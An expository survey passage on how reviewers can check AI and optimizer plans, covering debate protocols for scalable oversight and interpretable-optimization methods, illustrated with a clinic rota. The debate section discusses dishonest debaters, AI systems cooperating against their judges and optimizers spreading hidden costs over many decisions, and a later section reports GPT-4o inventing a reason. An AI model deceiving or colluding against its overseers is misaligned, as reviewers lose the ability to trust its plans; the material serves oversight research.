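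Suppose an agent defends a plan to merge two hospitals with a thousand forecasts. Each forecast is plausible, but together they add up to savings no similar merger has ever achieved. The reviewer has good reason to think something is wrong but can't identify a particular forecast to object to.

A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in terms a person can judge. For the computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would cancel much of the effort saved.

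### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's new estimates with the one he gave for the claim above, and Alice earns points if they disagree in the direction she predicted. At the bottom level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

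Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error is at most 0.01. She earns points in proportion to his error, so a flaw that neither of them can find earns her almost nothing.

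The paper proves that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can secure a minimum payoff in this game against any Bob, however powerful. It also proves that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds her average payoff close to what her correct answers alone would earn, using a bounded multiple of her computing effort. That multiple includes a factor of at least 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

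A suitable argument must be stable, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, overturning the claim that most do would take errors in a sixth of all the studies. That is a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 300 shifts have a qualified nurse has ρ = 300, because one shift without a qualified nurse makes it false.

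A program can check the 300 shifts directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division for future protocols, with machine-checked proofs for exact claims and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence. Claims about hidden harms fit this division less neatly. "This plan harms no ward" is as fragile as the claim about the shifts, and no program can check it unless somebody has listed the possible harms. A plan with slack is easier to defend. If a rota has spare nurses on most nights, the claim that it will work holds even if a few guesses about absences are wrong. The spare nurses make the plan score worse on the stated objective, but they also make the argument for it more stable.

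If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. An organization using it would reject some good plans, but it would not approve a bad plan because of an unstable argument.

The theorem is about training and holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the verdict in any one debate. It also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof uses the correct answers to construct him, which isn't practical, so training would have to find him. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

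### Replies from 2026

Li and colleagues removed the restriction to averages. In their protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true. She loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random to pursue. A linear program measures the sensitivity, and its dual gives Bob the probabilities for his pick. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when most don't, a random pick among the papers she counts as supporting catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, one false claim could change the majority, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

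In an argument with d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, and repeating the debate 191 times would catch the claim with 95% probability. If the argument splits each claim into 99 at each of the three levels, checking every final claim would take 970,299 judgments. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the 2025 protocol did not ensure.

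The paper also proves that any protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers needs at least roughly ρᵈ questions for such fragile arguments, whatever its debating rules.

All these theorems assume the human answers the final question correctly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that in practice a lying debater can win by being more convincing. It adds that most of the favorable experiments created an artificial need for the debaters' help by withholding reference material from the judge. Yudkowsky's more basic objection to setting AI systems against each other is that sufficiently capable ones could cooperate against the people judging them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters could use the transcript to disclose information they should not.

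*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in facts it has learned and they haven't, and that theories of oversight should therefore focus on learning. In the case of the nursing contracts, a debate could reveal the cost of the nurses if Bob had read the contracts too. If neither debater had read them, both could argue honestly without ever mentioning that cost.

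### Overlooked costs and costs out of reach

The clinic's original plan left out the night nurses because nobody looked. A standard list of questions or an opponent with access to the files could have prompted someone to ask about the ward.

The engineers who first put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators could not have foreseen the damage by looking harder, because the chemistry they needed was still unknown. Looking harder also doesn't help Bob find the factors of a huge number. When looking is infeasible, the reviewer has to ask for a different plan, such as one the organization can try in one place first, stop halfway, or run with slack. A trial won't reveal damage that takes forty years to appear, but it limits how much of the plan goes ahead before anyone knows about the damage.

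Yudkowsky's argument is about drawbacks that reviewers couldn't find even if they looked, while Christiano's appeal to experience is strongest for drawbacks that a competent reviewer could find by looking. Neither essay estimates how common each kind would be in the plans of powerful AI systems. An experiment could begin to distinguish the two kinds in ordinary plans. Researchers could plant a known drawback in a plan and tell half of the reviewers where to look. If only those reviewers found it, the rest had overlooked something they could have checked. If hardly anyone in either group found it, drawing more attention to that part of the plan probably wouldn't help.

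How much of a plan reviewers can check can also change. An AI assistant that reads every contract overnight could find costs that a manager with one free afternoon could not. An optimizer can make a cost harder to find by spreading it over thousands of small, interlocking decisions, and it may do so without any intent to deceive if the plans that score best happen to be structured that way.

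## Computational experiments on how much a simpler plan costs

Allowing an optimizer only simple plans is one way to stop it from spreading a cost over thousands of interlocking decisions. The clinic's manager could insist on equal numbers of routine and complex sessions, a rule that anyone can remember and check. With x = y, the clerical limit becomes 5x ≤ 18, so the best such plan has 3.6 sessions of each kind a week and is worth 8·3.6 = 28.8 points. The optimizer's plan is worth 36. The price of legibility is the objective value that an organization gives up by choosing a more legible plan over the optimal one. Here it is 7.2 points, or 20%.

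A simpler plan can't score higher than the optimizer's plan on the stated objective, because the optimizer could already have chosen it. But once the clinic includes overnight nursing in the objective, the equal plan is worth 4·3.6 = 14.4 points and the optimizer's plan 12, so the simpler plan is better.

That is luck, because the equal plan has fewer complex sessions, and the complex sessions happen to be the ones with the hidden cost. Other rules that are just as simple turn out differently.

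| Rule | Plan | Stated value | Price | Value after nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex sessions first, then routine | x = 2, y = 6 | 36 | 0% | 12 |
| Complex sessions only | x = 0, y = 6 | 30 | 17% | 6 |
| Equal numbers of both | x = y = 3.6 | 28.8 | 20% | 14.4 |
| Routine sessions first, then complex | x = 4, y = 3 | 27 | 25% | 15 |

"Complex sessions only" is the simplest of the four and the worst after nursing. If the model had instead left out a loss of 2 points per routine session, the equal plan would be worth 21.6 points and the optimizer's plan 32. A simple plan may make a hidden loss easier to notice, but it doesn't reduce the loss.

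Researchers have used larger problems, mostly routes through street networks, to measure how much worse a plan becomes when it must be legible. They define legibility in different ways, and the results depend heavily on the definition.

### A short rule for choosing among a few plans

To keep plans from changing completely whenever the data do, Goerigk and Hartisch choose a few plans in advance, together with a short decision tree for picking one of them. The user answers Q yes-or-no questions, each of which compares one cost with a threshold, and the answers lead to one of K = 2ᑫ plans. Given N typical lists of costs **c**₁, …, **c**_N, the optimizer chooses the questions, the thresholds and the plans together so as to minimize

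Σⱼ **c**ⱼᵀ**x**(j),

where **x**(j) is the plan that the tree assigns to case j.

In an example from Goerigk and Hartisch, an organization has to pick the two cheapest of five projects, and the costs vary over ten equally likely cases. The resulting rule fits in a small table.

| | Project 3 costs at most 6 | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs at most 5.5** | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
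| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

Over the ten cases, the rule costs 63 in total. Optimizing each case separately would cost 53, and using the best fixed pair, projects 3 and 5, would cost 93. The rule therefore costs 19% more than the optimum but achieves three quarters of the possible saving over the fixed pair.

The larger tests use a similar scale, on which 0% means always driving the best fixed route and 100% means driving the fastest route every time. On artificial grids of 100 junctions, the researchers compared their trees with a method that chooses freely among the same number of routes. With four routes, the tree scored one or two points lower on the traffic cases used to build it, and about three points lower on new cases once there were enough cases to learn from. This comparison somewhat favors the trees, because the other method got no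 more computing time than the tree method had needed, and the artificial traffic had built-in patterns for a tree to find.

Real traffic was harder. The researchers took 4,363 sets of travel speeds recorded in Chicago over 46 days, used half of them to build trees for 100 random trips, and tested the trees on the other half. Trees with four routes closed 17.6% of the gap, and trees with two routes closed 12.1%. When the questions could refer only to the day and the time, which a driver could read off a watch, four routes closed just 2.7%, barely better than always taking the same route. The better rules usually depended on the current speed on one street, often along the shore of Lake Michigan.

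The tree closed 17.6% of the gap between the fixed route and the fastest one, but it could still be close to optimal if that gap was small. For example, if the fixed route took 40 minutes on average and the fastest one 38, the tree would save about 21 seconds and be about 4% slower than the optimum.

Unlike a fresh optimum every morning, a tree also lets the reviewer study four routes once, and the approval then covers every later day on which drivers follow the rule. The tree's two questions are easy, but inspecting the routes they lead to still takes work. The Chicago tests left out short trips, so the fixed route for every trip had more than 50 street segments.

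### Leaving the details to people

*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) uses trees that lead to features of a plan and leave the rest to the user. For a budget, the features could be the amounts to spend on marketing, production and research, and a manager would choose the projects. For a route, they could be the districts to cross, in order, since a driver rarely wants a list of 50 street segments.

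The team divided Chicago into eleven districts and generated artificial traffic with four patterns that depended on the day and time. They built trees from ten cases and tested them on 1,000 others. On a scale where 0 is one fixed route and 1 is the optimum, the new trees scored 0.86 and the older kind, which prescribes complete routes, scored 0.40. An illustrative tree in the paper scored 0.89.

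These scores depend on the assumption that the driver always finds the fastest route through the prescribed districts. The effect of that assumption is clearest on an artificial grid of 81 junctions. When every junction was its own district, so that the tree prescribed the whole route, trees with four end points scored 0.52 on new cases. They scored 0.88 with nine districts and a perfect 1.00 with one, but with only one district the rule gives no instructions and the simulated driver solves the entire problem.

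So part of the measured gain comes from moving work from the optimizer to a person, whose effort isn't counted. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge that a courier may know the districts, while a tourist landing at the airport would do better with a specific route. A reviewer can easily check afterwards whether a driver crossed the right districts in the right order, but approving the rule means approving every route that fits it. One of those routes might pass a school at closing time, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the district list.

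### Plans that resemble past ones

People often justify a plan by pointing to a similar one that worked. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, build this habit into the search. Their optimizer minimizes

α·f(**x**) + (1 − α)·Σᵢ wᵢ·d(φ(**x**), φ(**x**ⁱ)).

Here f(**x**) is the plan's cost, **x**ⁱ is the plan used in past case i, φ lists the features people care about, and d measures how far apart two such lists are. The weight wᵢ is larger for past cases that resemble the present one and can be negative for plans people don't want to repeat. Lowering α makes the optimizer accept a higher cost for greater similarity.

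Suppose the clinic held four routine and three complex sessions a week last year. The new proposal of two routine and six complex sessions differs by five sessions and is worth 9 points more. If the manager deducts less than 9/5 = 1.8 points for each session of difference, the optimizer still proposes the new plan. Above 1.8, it returns to last year's plan.

Adding similarity can make a problem much harder to solve. Aigner and colleagues prove that the resulting problem can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, even with a single past case, no costs and complete freedom to include or leave out each item. The proof uses a classic puzzle that asks whether you can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. If the feature is the sum of the chosen numbers and the past plan's sum is half the total, a perfectly similar plan exists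 only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding a plan guaranteed to be nearly as similar as possible is just as hard, because it would reveal whether a perfect match exists.

The difficulty disappears for some natural features. Suppose two routes count as similar when they use the same bridges. The optimizer can then raise the weight of each bridge that past routes avoided, lower the weight of each bridge they used, and solve an ordinary problem. This works for shortest paths in one-way networks where a driver can never return to the same junction. In general street networks, lowering a street's weight can make it negative, and the problem becomes NP-hard again, even with one past case and one important street. A standard solver still needed at most a few seconds for each Chicago problem.

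To measure the trade-off, the researchers varied α and recorded cost and similarity to the five most similar past cases. A similarity of 1 meant that a route was as close to those cases as any route could be.

| Test, averaged over 50 runs | Similarity of the cheapest route | Extra cost of a more similar route |
|---|---|---|
| Two artificial grids joined by three bridges | about 0.7 | about 20% for more than 0.9 |
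| Chicago street network | about 0.75 | under 3% for 1 |

Aigner and colleagues conclude that the loss in plan quality can be very small. One reason is that the "past decisions" in these tests were shortest routes that the researchers had computed for earlier traffic. The Chicago test therefore shows that a route can closely resemble other optimized routes and still be nearly optimal. Routes that dispatchers had chosen by habit might be further from the optimum, and matching them could reduce plan quality more.

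Real past plans would have an advantage over computed ones because they can reflect limits that nobody wrote down. If the clinic held only three complex sessions last year because the ward ran out of night nurses, a new plan that resembles last year's avoids the same shortage even if nobody recorded it. But past plans can also pass their faults on to new ones. The paper gives the example of a shift plan that always assigns the same staff to unpopular shifts. A new rota that resembled it would score well on similarity and be just as unfair.

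### Getting there in small steps

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, study models that make predictions rather than plans, but their way of measuring the price carries over. They observe that people read a model piece by piece, for example one branch of a decision tree at a time. They therefore treat a model as the end of a sequence of simpler ones, m₁, m₂, …, m_K, each a small step from the one before. If c(mₖ) is the prediction error after step k, the sequence has an interpretability loss of

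γ·c(m₁) + γ²·c(m₂) + … + γᴷ·c(m_K).

A model's loss is the lowest loss of any sequence of steps leading to it. A large γ favors models that can be reached in few steps, while a small γ favors sequences whose early steps are already accurate. The price of interpretability is the final accuracy a user must give up to reduce this loss.

The measure distinguishes between models that a simple count treats as equal. In one example, two decision trees that sort flowers into species each have three splits and misclassify two flowers. The first split in one tree separates most of the flowers correctly, while the first split in the other does little to separate them, and that tree makes sense only when complete. The two trees would be equally easy to understand if judged by size, the kind of measure that Goerigk and Hartisch use.

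The main experiment predicts the average test scores of Californian schools. The starting model used only the share of pupils with subsidized lunches and had an error of 0.122, while the best model using all ten features had an error of 0.095. Four small changes reduced the error to 0.097: adding district income, reducing the weight on lunches, adding the share of pupils learning English, and adding spending per pupil. The first change alone didn't noticeably reduce the error, but the later changes built on it. A method that picked the best immediate improvement at each step did well at first but then stopped improving.

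An organization could present a plan as a series of changes in the same way. If the clinic now holds four routine and three complex sessions, the new plan takes two steps. Dropping two routine sessions loses 6 points and frees 6 clerical hours. Adding three complex sessions uses those hours and gains 15 points. A manager who looks at the second step alone only has to consider what three more complex sessions a week would involve, and may well think of the night nurses. Bertsimas and colleagues did not test this approach on plans or on people.

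### Meeting expectations or correcting them

A plan can also be hard to accept when the reviewer understands the task differently from the planner. Researchers in human-aware planning, which takes people's beliefs into account, give the planner its own model of the task, M_R, and an estimate of the observer's model, M_H. When the two differ, a plan that is optimal in M_R can look wasteful or even impossible to the observer.

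Model reconciliation corrects the observer's model, but only as far as the plan requires. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) defines it as finding the lowest-cost set of corrections E for which the plan is optimal in the corrected model M_H + E. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander follows its progress on a map. The commander wrongly believes that one passage is clear and that another is blocked. Correcting these two beliefs makes the robot's route optimal on the commander's map, so the robot doesn't have to report an unlocked door elsewhere. The robot could instead take a third passage that both maps show, after clearing away rubble at considerable cost. That route needs no corrections, though it isn't optimal on either map.

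A method called MEGA chooses the plan and the corrections together. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have it minimize

|E| + α·(C(π) − C*),

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of plan π to the robot, and C* is the lowest possible cost. The plan must be optimal in the corrected model. With α = 0, MEGA picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections. With a large enough α, it picks the robot's cheapest plan and the smallest set of corrections that justifies it.

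The researchers compared three kinds of plan on search-and-rescue maps.

| Plan | Corrections (average) | Cost to the robot (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the observer expects | 0 | 16 |

Fully meeting the observer's expectations nearly tripled the average cost, but a single correction avoided most of that increase. The averages come from partly different sets of maps, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. MEGA can also be slow to find the balance, because it solves a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. For one problem with a bartending robot, the search took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two places and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

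MEGA assumes that the planner knows exactly what the observer believes and is right wherever the two disagree. The second assumption is a serious weakness when there are hidden costs. Suppose the clinic's manager already counts the night nurses and so expects four routine and three complex sessions. Model reconciliation would justify the optimizer's plan with the explanation that a complex session is worth 5 points, not 1. A manager who accepted this would replace a correct belief with a false one.

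But the correction also shows where the two models disagree, and a manager who asked what happened to the other 4 points would find the omission. If the optimizer had proposed the expected plan, the clinic would have received the better schedule this time, but the error would have stayed in the model.

### When the simpler plan costs nothing

Sometimes an optimal plan is also simple. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove this in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* for mazes whose obstacles are axis-aligned rectangles or boxes. For a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, some decision tree gives a shortest route from every starting point, and its depth grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ.

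In two dimensions, lines drawn through the edges of all the obstacles and through the goal divide the maze into rectangles. From any free starting point, at least one shortest route goes to a corner of the surrounding rectangle and then from corner to corner. The tree therefore only has to locate the rectangle, by repeatedly halving the list of lines, and then compare at most four corners. With 100 obstacles there are at most 201 lines in each direction, so locating the rectangle takes at most 16 questions.

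Legibility doesn't make the plan any worse here, but it extends only to single decisions, which a person can follow through the tree. The same 100 obstacles can produce about 40,000 rectangles, so nobody could review the whole policy by reading it. In many dimensions, even a single decision becomes long to follow, since 2ᵈ is already 1,024 for d = 10.

A simpler plan also sacrifices nothing when it ties for the best score. Mansour and colleagues show two optimal policies for the same maze that need trees of different depths. The clinic would face a tie if it valued a complex session at 2 points. Two routine and six complex sessions, four routine and three complex, or 3.6 of each would then all be worth 18 points. A solver typically reports whichever optimal plan it reaches first, so the manager would have to ask for the plan with equal numbers. Goerigk and Hartisch suggest a similar step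 for their trees, which is to check after the search whether one plan is optimal at several end points, since using it for all of them can shorten the rule without worsening the result.

A small change in point values can break an exact tie. At 2.1 points per complex session, the equal plan would be worth 18.36 points and the best plan 18.6, so the equal plan would be worth a little over 1% less.

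### Do these measures capture checkability?

The experiments measure a plan's cost directly, but they use substitutes for its legibility: the number of questions in a tree, the distance from past plans, the quality of intermediate steps, or the number of corrections. Each is somewhat related to checking. For example, a reviewer can inspect four standing routes more thoroughly than a new one every day, and a short list of corrections shows where to look for a disagreement. But none of these substitutes measures whether a reviewer would find an error.

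A plan can easily score well on some of these measures without helping the reviewer at all. Aigner and colleagues warn that a feature such as "the route leaves the starting point" would make every route perfectly similar to every past one. They assume that somebody has chosen features people understand. An optimizer makes this problem worse because it searches for the plan with the best objective value among those that pass the test, and it isn't rewarded for making the plan clear in other respects. In Chicago it produced trees with very few questions, but a reviewer who reads a question about the speed on one stretch of lakeside road learns little about why the answer should change the whole route.

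Similarity to past plans could even make checking worse, because people scrutinize familiar plans less. If last year's plan had a cost that nobody noticed, this year's will probably have it too.

Goerigk and colleagues claim that small trees make missing constraints and badly chosen thresholds immediately obvious to people without training in optimization. This benefit would matter most to the clinic's manager, but their experiments used simulated users and didn't test it. Goerigk and Hartisch had already called for trials with decision makers to see which rules they accept. Such trials wouldn't show whether people can check a rule, since they may accept a simple one that contains a mistake.

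Chakraborti and colleagues showed plans to 27 people, who had to judge whether each one was optimal. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The researchers think this happened partly because the scoring rules rewarded caution and partly because people don't work out optimal routes in their heads. Participants had also been told that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, eight times the reward for a correct judgment. But none of the plans was impossible, so the study could not show how often participants would have caught one.

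## Computational tests of explanations and alternative plans

An organization can let its optimizer search without restricting it to simple plans, then ask questions about the plan it returns. Asking questions doesn't worsen performance on the stated objective unless the answers lead the reviewer to choose a different plan. Most research so far tests whether a computer can answer such questions quickly and whether the answers are correct for the model.

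### Asking why the plan lacks something

The clinic's manager looks at the proposed plan of two routine and six complex sessions and asks why it doesn't have four routine ones. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by showing why the plan was chosen over one with a feature the reviewer expected. The simplest way to compute an answer is to add the feature to the model as a requirement and solve it again. Four routine sessions use 12 of the 18 clerical hours, which leaves room for three complex sessions. The new plan is worth 27 points, 9 fewer than the proposed one.

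Solving again can end in three ways. There may be no feasible plan, as when the board demanded four routine and six complex sessions. The best plan that meets the demand may be worth exactly as much as the original, in which case the solver's choice between them was arbitrary. Or that plan may be worth less than the original, as it is here.

"It would cost 9 points" gives the manager a price but no reason. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, present a method called X-MILP that looks for the reason directly. It asks for a plan that meets the demand and is at least as good as the optimum:

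3x + 5y ≥ 36, x ≥ 4, x ≤ 4, y ≤ 6, 3x + 2y ≤ 18.

No such plan exists. The solver then looks for a smaller set of these conditions that is still contradictory but becomes consistent if any one is dropped. In the clinic, that set consists of the 36 points, the four routine sessions and the 18 clerical hours. Multiplying the clerical limit by 5/2 gives 7.5x + 5y ≤ 45, and subtracting 3x + 5y ≥ 36 leaves 4.5x ≤ 9, or x ≤ 2. The manager can now be told that, with 18 clerical hours, a plan worth 36 points has room for at most two routine sessions, regardless of the number of specialists.

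Larger plans can have a dozen reasons or more. X-MILP arranges them in a "graph of reasons", with one node for each condition and a line between any two that involve the same decision. The graph is always connected, because separate pieces would share no decisions and each could be satisfied on its own, so the whole set could be satisfied too. An expert writes a sentence template for each type of condition, such as "activity 7 must finish before activity 12 starts".

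Lera-Leri and colleagues tried eight types of question on each of 1,440 project-scheduling problems with 30 to 90 activities. The median explanation took 3.3 seconds to compute, while the median problem had taken 31.2 seconds to solve, and more than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. Explanation times were less predictable for auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. For one type of auction with 100 or 200 bids, an explanation took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as finding the winning bids.

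X-MILP doesn't guarantee the shortest possible list of reasons. An algorithm with that guarantee shortened the list by more than two reasons in only 7% of cases and took about 40,000 times as long on average. A bigger limitation for a reviewer is that X-MILP reports only one set of conditions that conflicts with a demand, even though there can be many. An organization that removes the reported obstacle may find that another still blocks the demand.

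### Letting a language model word the reasons

A later system, LLMxMIP, passes the graph of reasons to a language model and prompts it to write a paragraph. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) tested the system on project schedules and on plans for a six-semester computing degree.

In one example, a student asks why the plan doesn't put the introductory programming course in semester 4. The solver finds eight conditions that rule it out. Two follow-on courses require the introductory one, and both run only in spring. Students must pass one of them before a compulsory course on operating systems, which runs only in autumn. Semester 4 is a spring semester, so the follow-on course would come in semester 6 and the operating systems course in semester 7, but there are only six semesters.

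The language model GPT-4o covered all eight conditions in its answer when it was given the graph, but only three when it was given the same conditions as a plain list. The second answer also included a vague statement that university rules may restrict when students can take certain subjects. The averages over 65 questions of each kind show the same pattern.

| Type of plan | Share of reasons mentioned, plain list | Share of reasons mentioned, graph |
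|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 64% | 84% |
| Project schedules | 69% | 85% |

The plain list was enough when there were fewer than five reasons. The graph didn't make the degree explanations easier to read, and a standard readability formula estimated that readers would need about 21 years of formal education to understand either version.

The solver also protects against invented reasons. When asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, GPT-4o, working only from the plan and the data, wrongly replied that placing it there would violate the prerequisites of later courses. The solver finds no contradiction with the course in semester 3, so LLMxMIP tells the student that this alternative is equally good.

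The share of reasons mentioned is an incomplete test of faithfulness because it doesn't count invented reasons. A paragraph that listed all eight reasons and made up a ninth would still score 100%. Even with the graph, the language model left out about one reason in six. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o and may omit fewer. Whether or not they do, an organization can print the solver's list beside the paragraph so that a reviewer can see what the paragraph leaves out or adds.

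### Wishes that exclude one another

A reviewer often has several wishes and doesn't know which to give up. Asking about them one at a time can mislead, because wishes that are each possible may be impossible together. Researchers in automated planning therefore compute plan-property dependencies, which identify sets of wishes that no single plan can fulfill.

Suppose people at the clinic have four wishes:

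- at least three routine sessions
- at least four complex sessions
- at least 33 points
- at least two clerical hours left free

A program tests combinations of wishes, starting with the smallest, by adding each combination to the model and checking whether a feasible plan remains. Once it finds a conflict, it can skip every larger combination that contains it. Here it finds two conflicts. The first is between three routine sessions and 33 points, because the best plan with three routine sessions has 4.5 complex ones and is worth only 31.5 points. The second is between three routine sessions, four complex sessions and two free hours, because the sessions need 3·3 + 2·4 = 17 hours and the free hours leave only 16. Any two of those three wishes are compatible.

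The result covers every feasible plan, so the manager knows that no other rota would fulfill all four wishes. Dropping the wish for three routine sessions resolves both conflicts. But the number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra wish. Ten wishes have 1,023 combinations, and for a large rota each check can be a hard problem in itself.

A wish can also bring in knowledge that the model lacks. If the head nurse asks for at most four complex sessions because of the nights, the program will report that this conflicts with the 33 points, since the best plan with four complex sessions is worth only 30. The model still contains nothing about nursing, but the manager now has a reason to ask why the nurse wants the limit.

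### What would have to be different

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change in the data for a different plan to be best. The answer depends on which data the reviewer allows to change. If the value of a complex session fell from 5 points to 2, the best plan would be four routine and three complex sessions. If only the clerical hours could change, they would have to rise from 18 to at least 24 for the best plan to include a fourth routine session, and at 24 hours that plan would also have six complex sessions.

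*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak counterfactuals, which are changes that make at least one optimal plan have the desired feature, from strong ones, which make every optimal plan have it. At exactly 2 points per complex session, the clinic's two plans tie, so this change is only a weak counterfactual. A strong one needs a value below 2. If fractions are allowed, there is no smallest such change, because 1.99 works, 1.999 also works and is a smaller change, and so on.

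Finding a counterfactual means searching over data, and each candidate set of data defines its own optimization problem. Integer programs generally lack the short proofs of optimality that linear programs have, so the search must check that the desired plan beats every rival. The algorithm by Engelhardt and colleagues works in rounds. Each round finds the smallest change in the data that makes the desired plan beat a short list of rivals, then solves the original problem with the changed data. If this produces a better plan, that plan joins the list and another round begins.

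The number of rounds can be very large. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems one level above NP. No known algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time, even if it could solve any NP problem instantly. The result holds even if only one constraint can change.

Each test problem was to find the cheapest set of items whose total weight reaches a target. The problems had at most 40 items, and each weight could change by up to 5%. Of 960 cases, the algorithms found the smallest possible change in 668 and reported in 250 that no permitted change would work. The other 42 reached the ten-hour time limit.

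Where a counterfactual existed, it changed the weights by only 0.25% on average. Few organizations know their data that precisely, so in these cases the choice between the reported plan and the desired one depended on differences too small for most organizations to measure. A reviewer should probably treat such plans as tied.

The answers can also be strange. In a problem with ten items, the smallest change that would get one rejected item chosen was to make three of the chosen items slightly lighter, leaving the rejected item's own weight unchanged. If the items were funding applications, the rejected applicant would learn that they would have succeeded if three other people's proposals had been a little weaker, which may be true but gives them nothing to act on.

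*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) gives up the guarantee of finding the smallest change in return for speed. Its method draws many random versions of the data and solves each one twice, once as it stands and once with the desired feature required. If the two best values are equal, that version is a counterfactual. The method then builds a decision tree to separate counterfactuals from the other versions, uses it to look for a counterfactual closer to the real data, and moves the result towards that data for as long as it remains a counterfactual.

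On 125 problems like those of Engelhardt and colleagues, the median change was less than 3% larger with the faster method than with the exact algorithm, and the median time fell from 989 seconds to 21. The faster method had a slight advantage because it could use fractional weights and the exact algorithm could not. In 13 further cases only the exact algorithm found a counterfactual, and in two others only the faster methods did.

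The tree method also works when many constraints can change. Goerigk and colleagues applied it to decisions about where to open facilities for 50 customers, with up to 50 possible sites, and it found a counterfactual in 82 of 100 cases. No exact method can handle problems of this size, so nobody knows how close these counterfactuals are to the smallest change. In the other 18 cases, a resident who asked why their district had no clinic would get no answer, and the method doesn't show whether no counterfactual exists or the search missed one.

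### Plans that are nearly as good

Instead of waiting for a question, an optimizer can offer the reviewer other plans. A near-optimal alternative is a different plan whose objective value is within a stated margin of the best. The search has two steps. The optimizer first finds the lowest cost f*. It then turns the cost into a constraint and looks for plans that are as different as possible:

minimize Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ subject to **x** ∈ 𝒳 and f(**x**) ≤ (1 + ε)·f*.

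The margin ε might be 10%. The weights wᵢ determine which decisions the search pushes up or down, and each new set of weights can produce another plan.

The clinic maximizes points, so a 10% margin means accepting any plan worth at least 32.4 points. Minimizing the number of complex sessions gives one alternative, and minimizing routine sessions gives another.

| Plan | Routine | Complex | Stated value | Clerical hours | Value after nursing |
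|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's proposal | 2 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Fewest complex sessions | 2.8 | 4.8 | 32.4 | 18 | 13.2 |
| Fewest routine sessions | 0.8 | 6 | 32.4 | 14.4 | 8.4 |

This table shows a manager that the number of complex sessions isn't fixed at six, and the manager may then ask ward staff which number they would prefer. The optimizer can't rank the alternatives once nursing counts, and one of them is much worse than the original proposal. A 10% margin is also too narrow to include the clinic's best plan, four routine and three complex sessions, which appears only when the margin reaches 25%.

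In a linear program, any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so a computer can produce almost unlimited alternatives. Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, generated about a million designs for producing hydrogen in Morocco and shipping or piping it to Belgium, all within 10% of the lowest cost. They wanted alternatives because local opposition, regulation or politics can block the cheapest design, and these obstacles are hard to model. Solar power, wind power and storage were each dispensable. If wind power is restricted, designs that combine solar power with storage and carry the hydrogen as methanol stay within the 10% margin. If storage is restricted, designs that use wind power and carry the hydrogen as ammonia or methane also do.

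Kchaou and colleagues used decision trees to summarize a million designs, too many for anyone to read. In *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, Dubois and Ernst (2021) instead look for what all the near-optimal plans have in common. They find the least transmission capacity that any plan for Europe's electricity grid can include while staying within the allowed margin of the optimum. The same calculation for the clinic shows that every plan within 10% of the optimum has at least 4.8 complex sessions. A head nurse can check that minimum against the ward's staffing without looking at the plans themselves.

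### 691 energy plans for one campus

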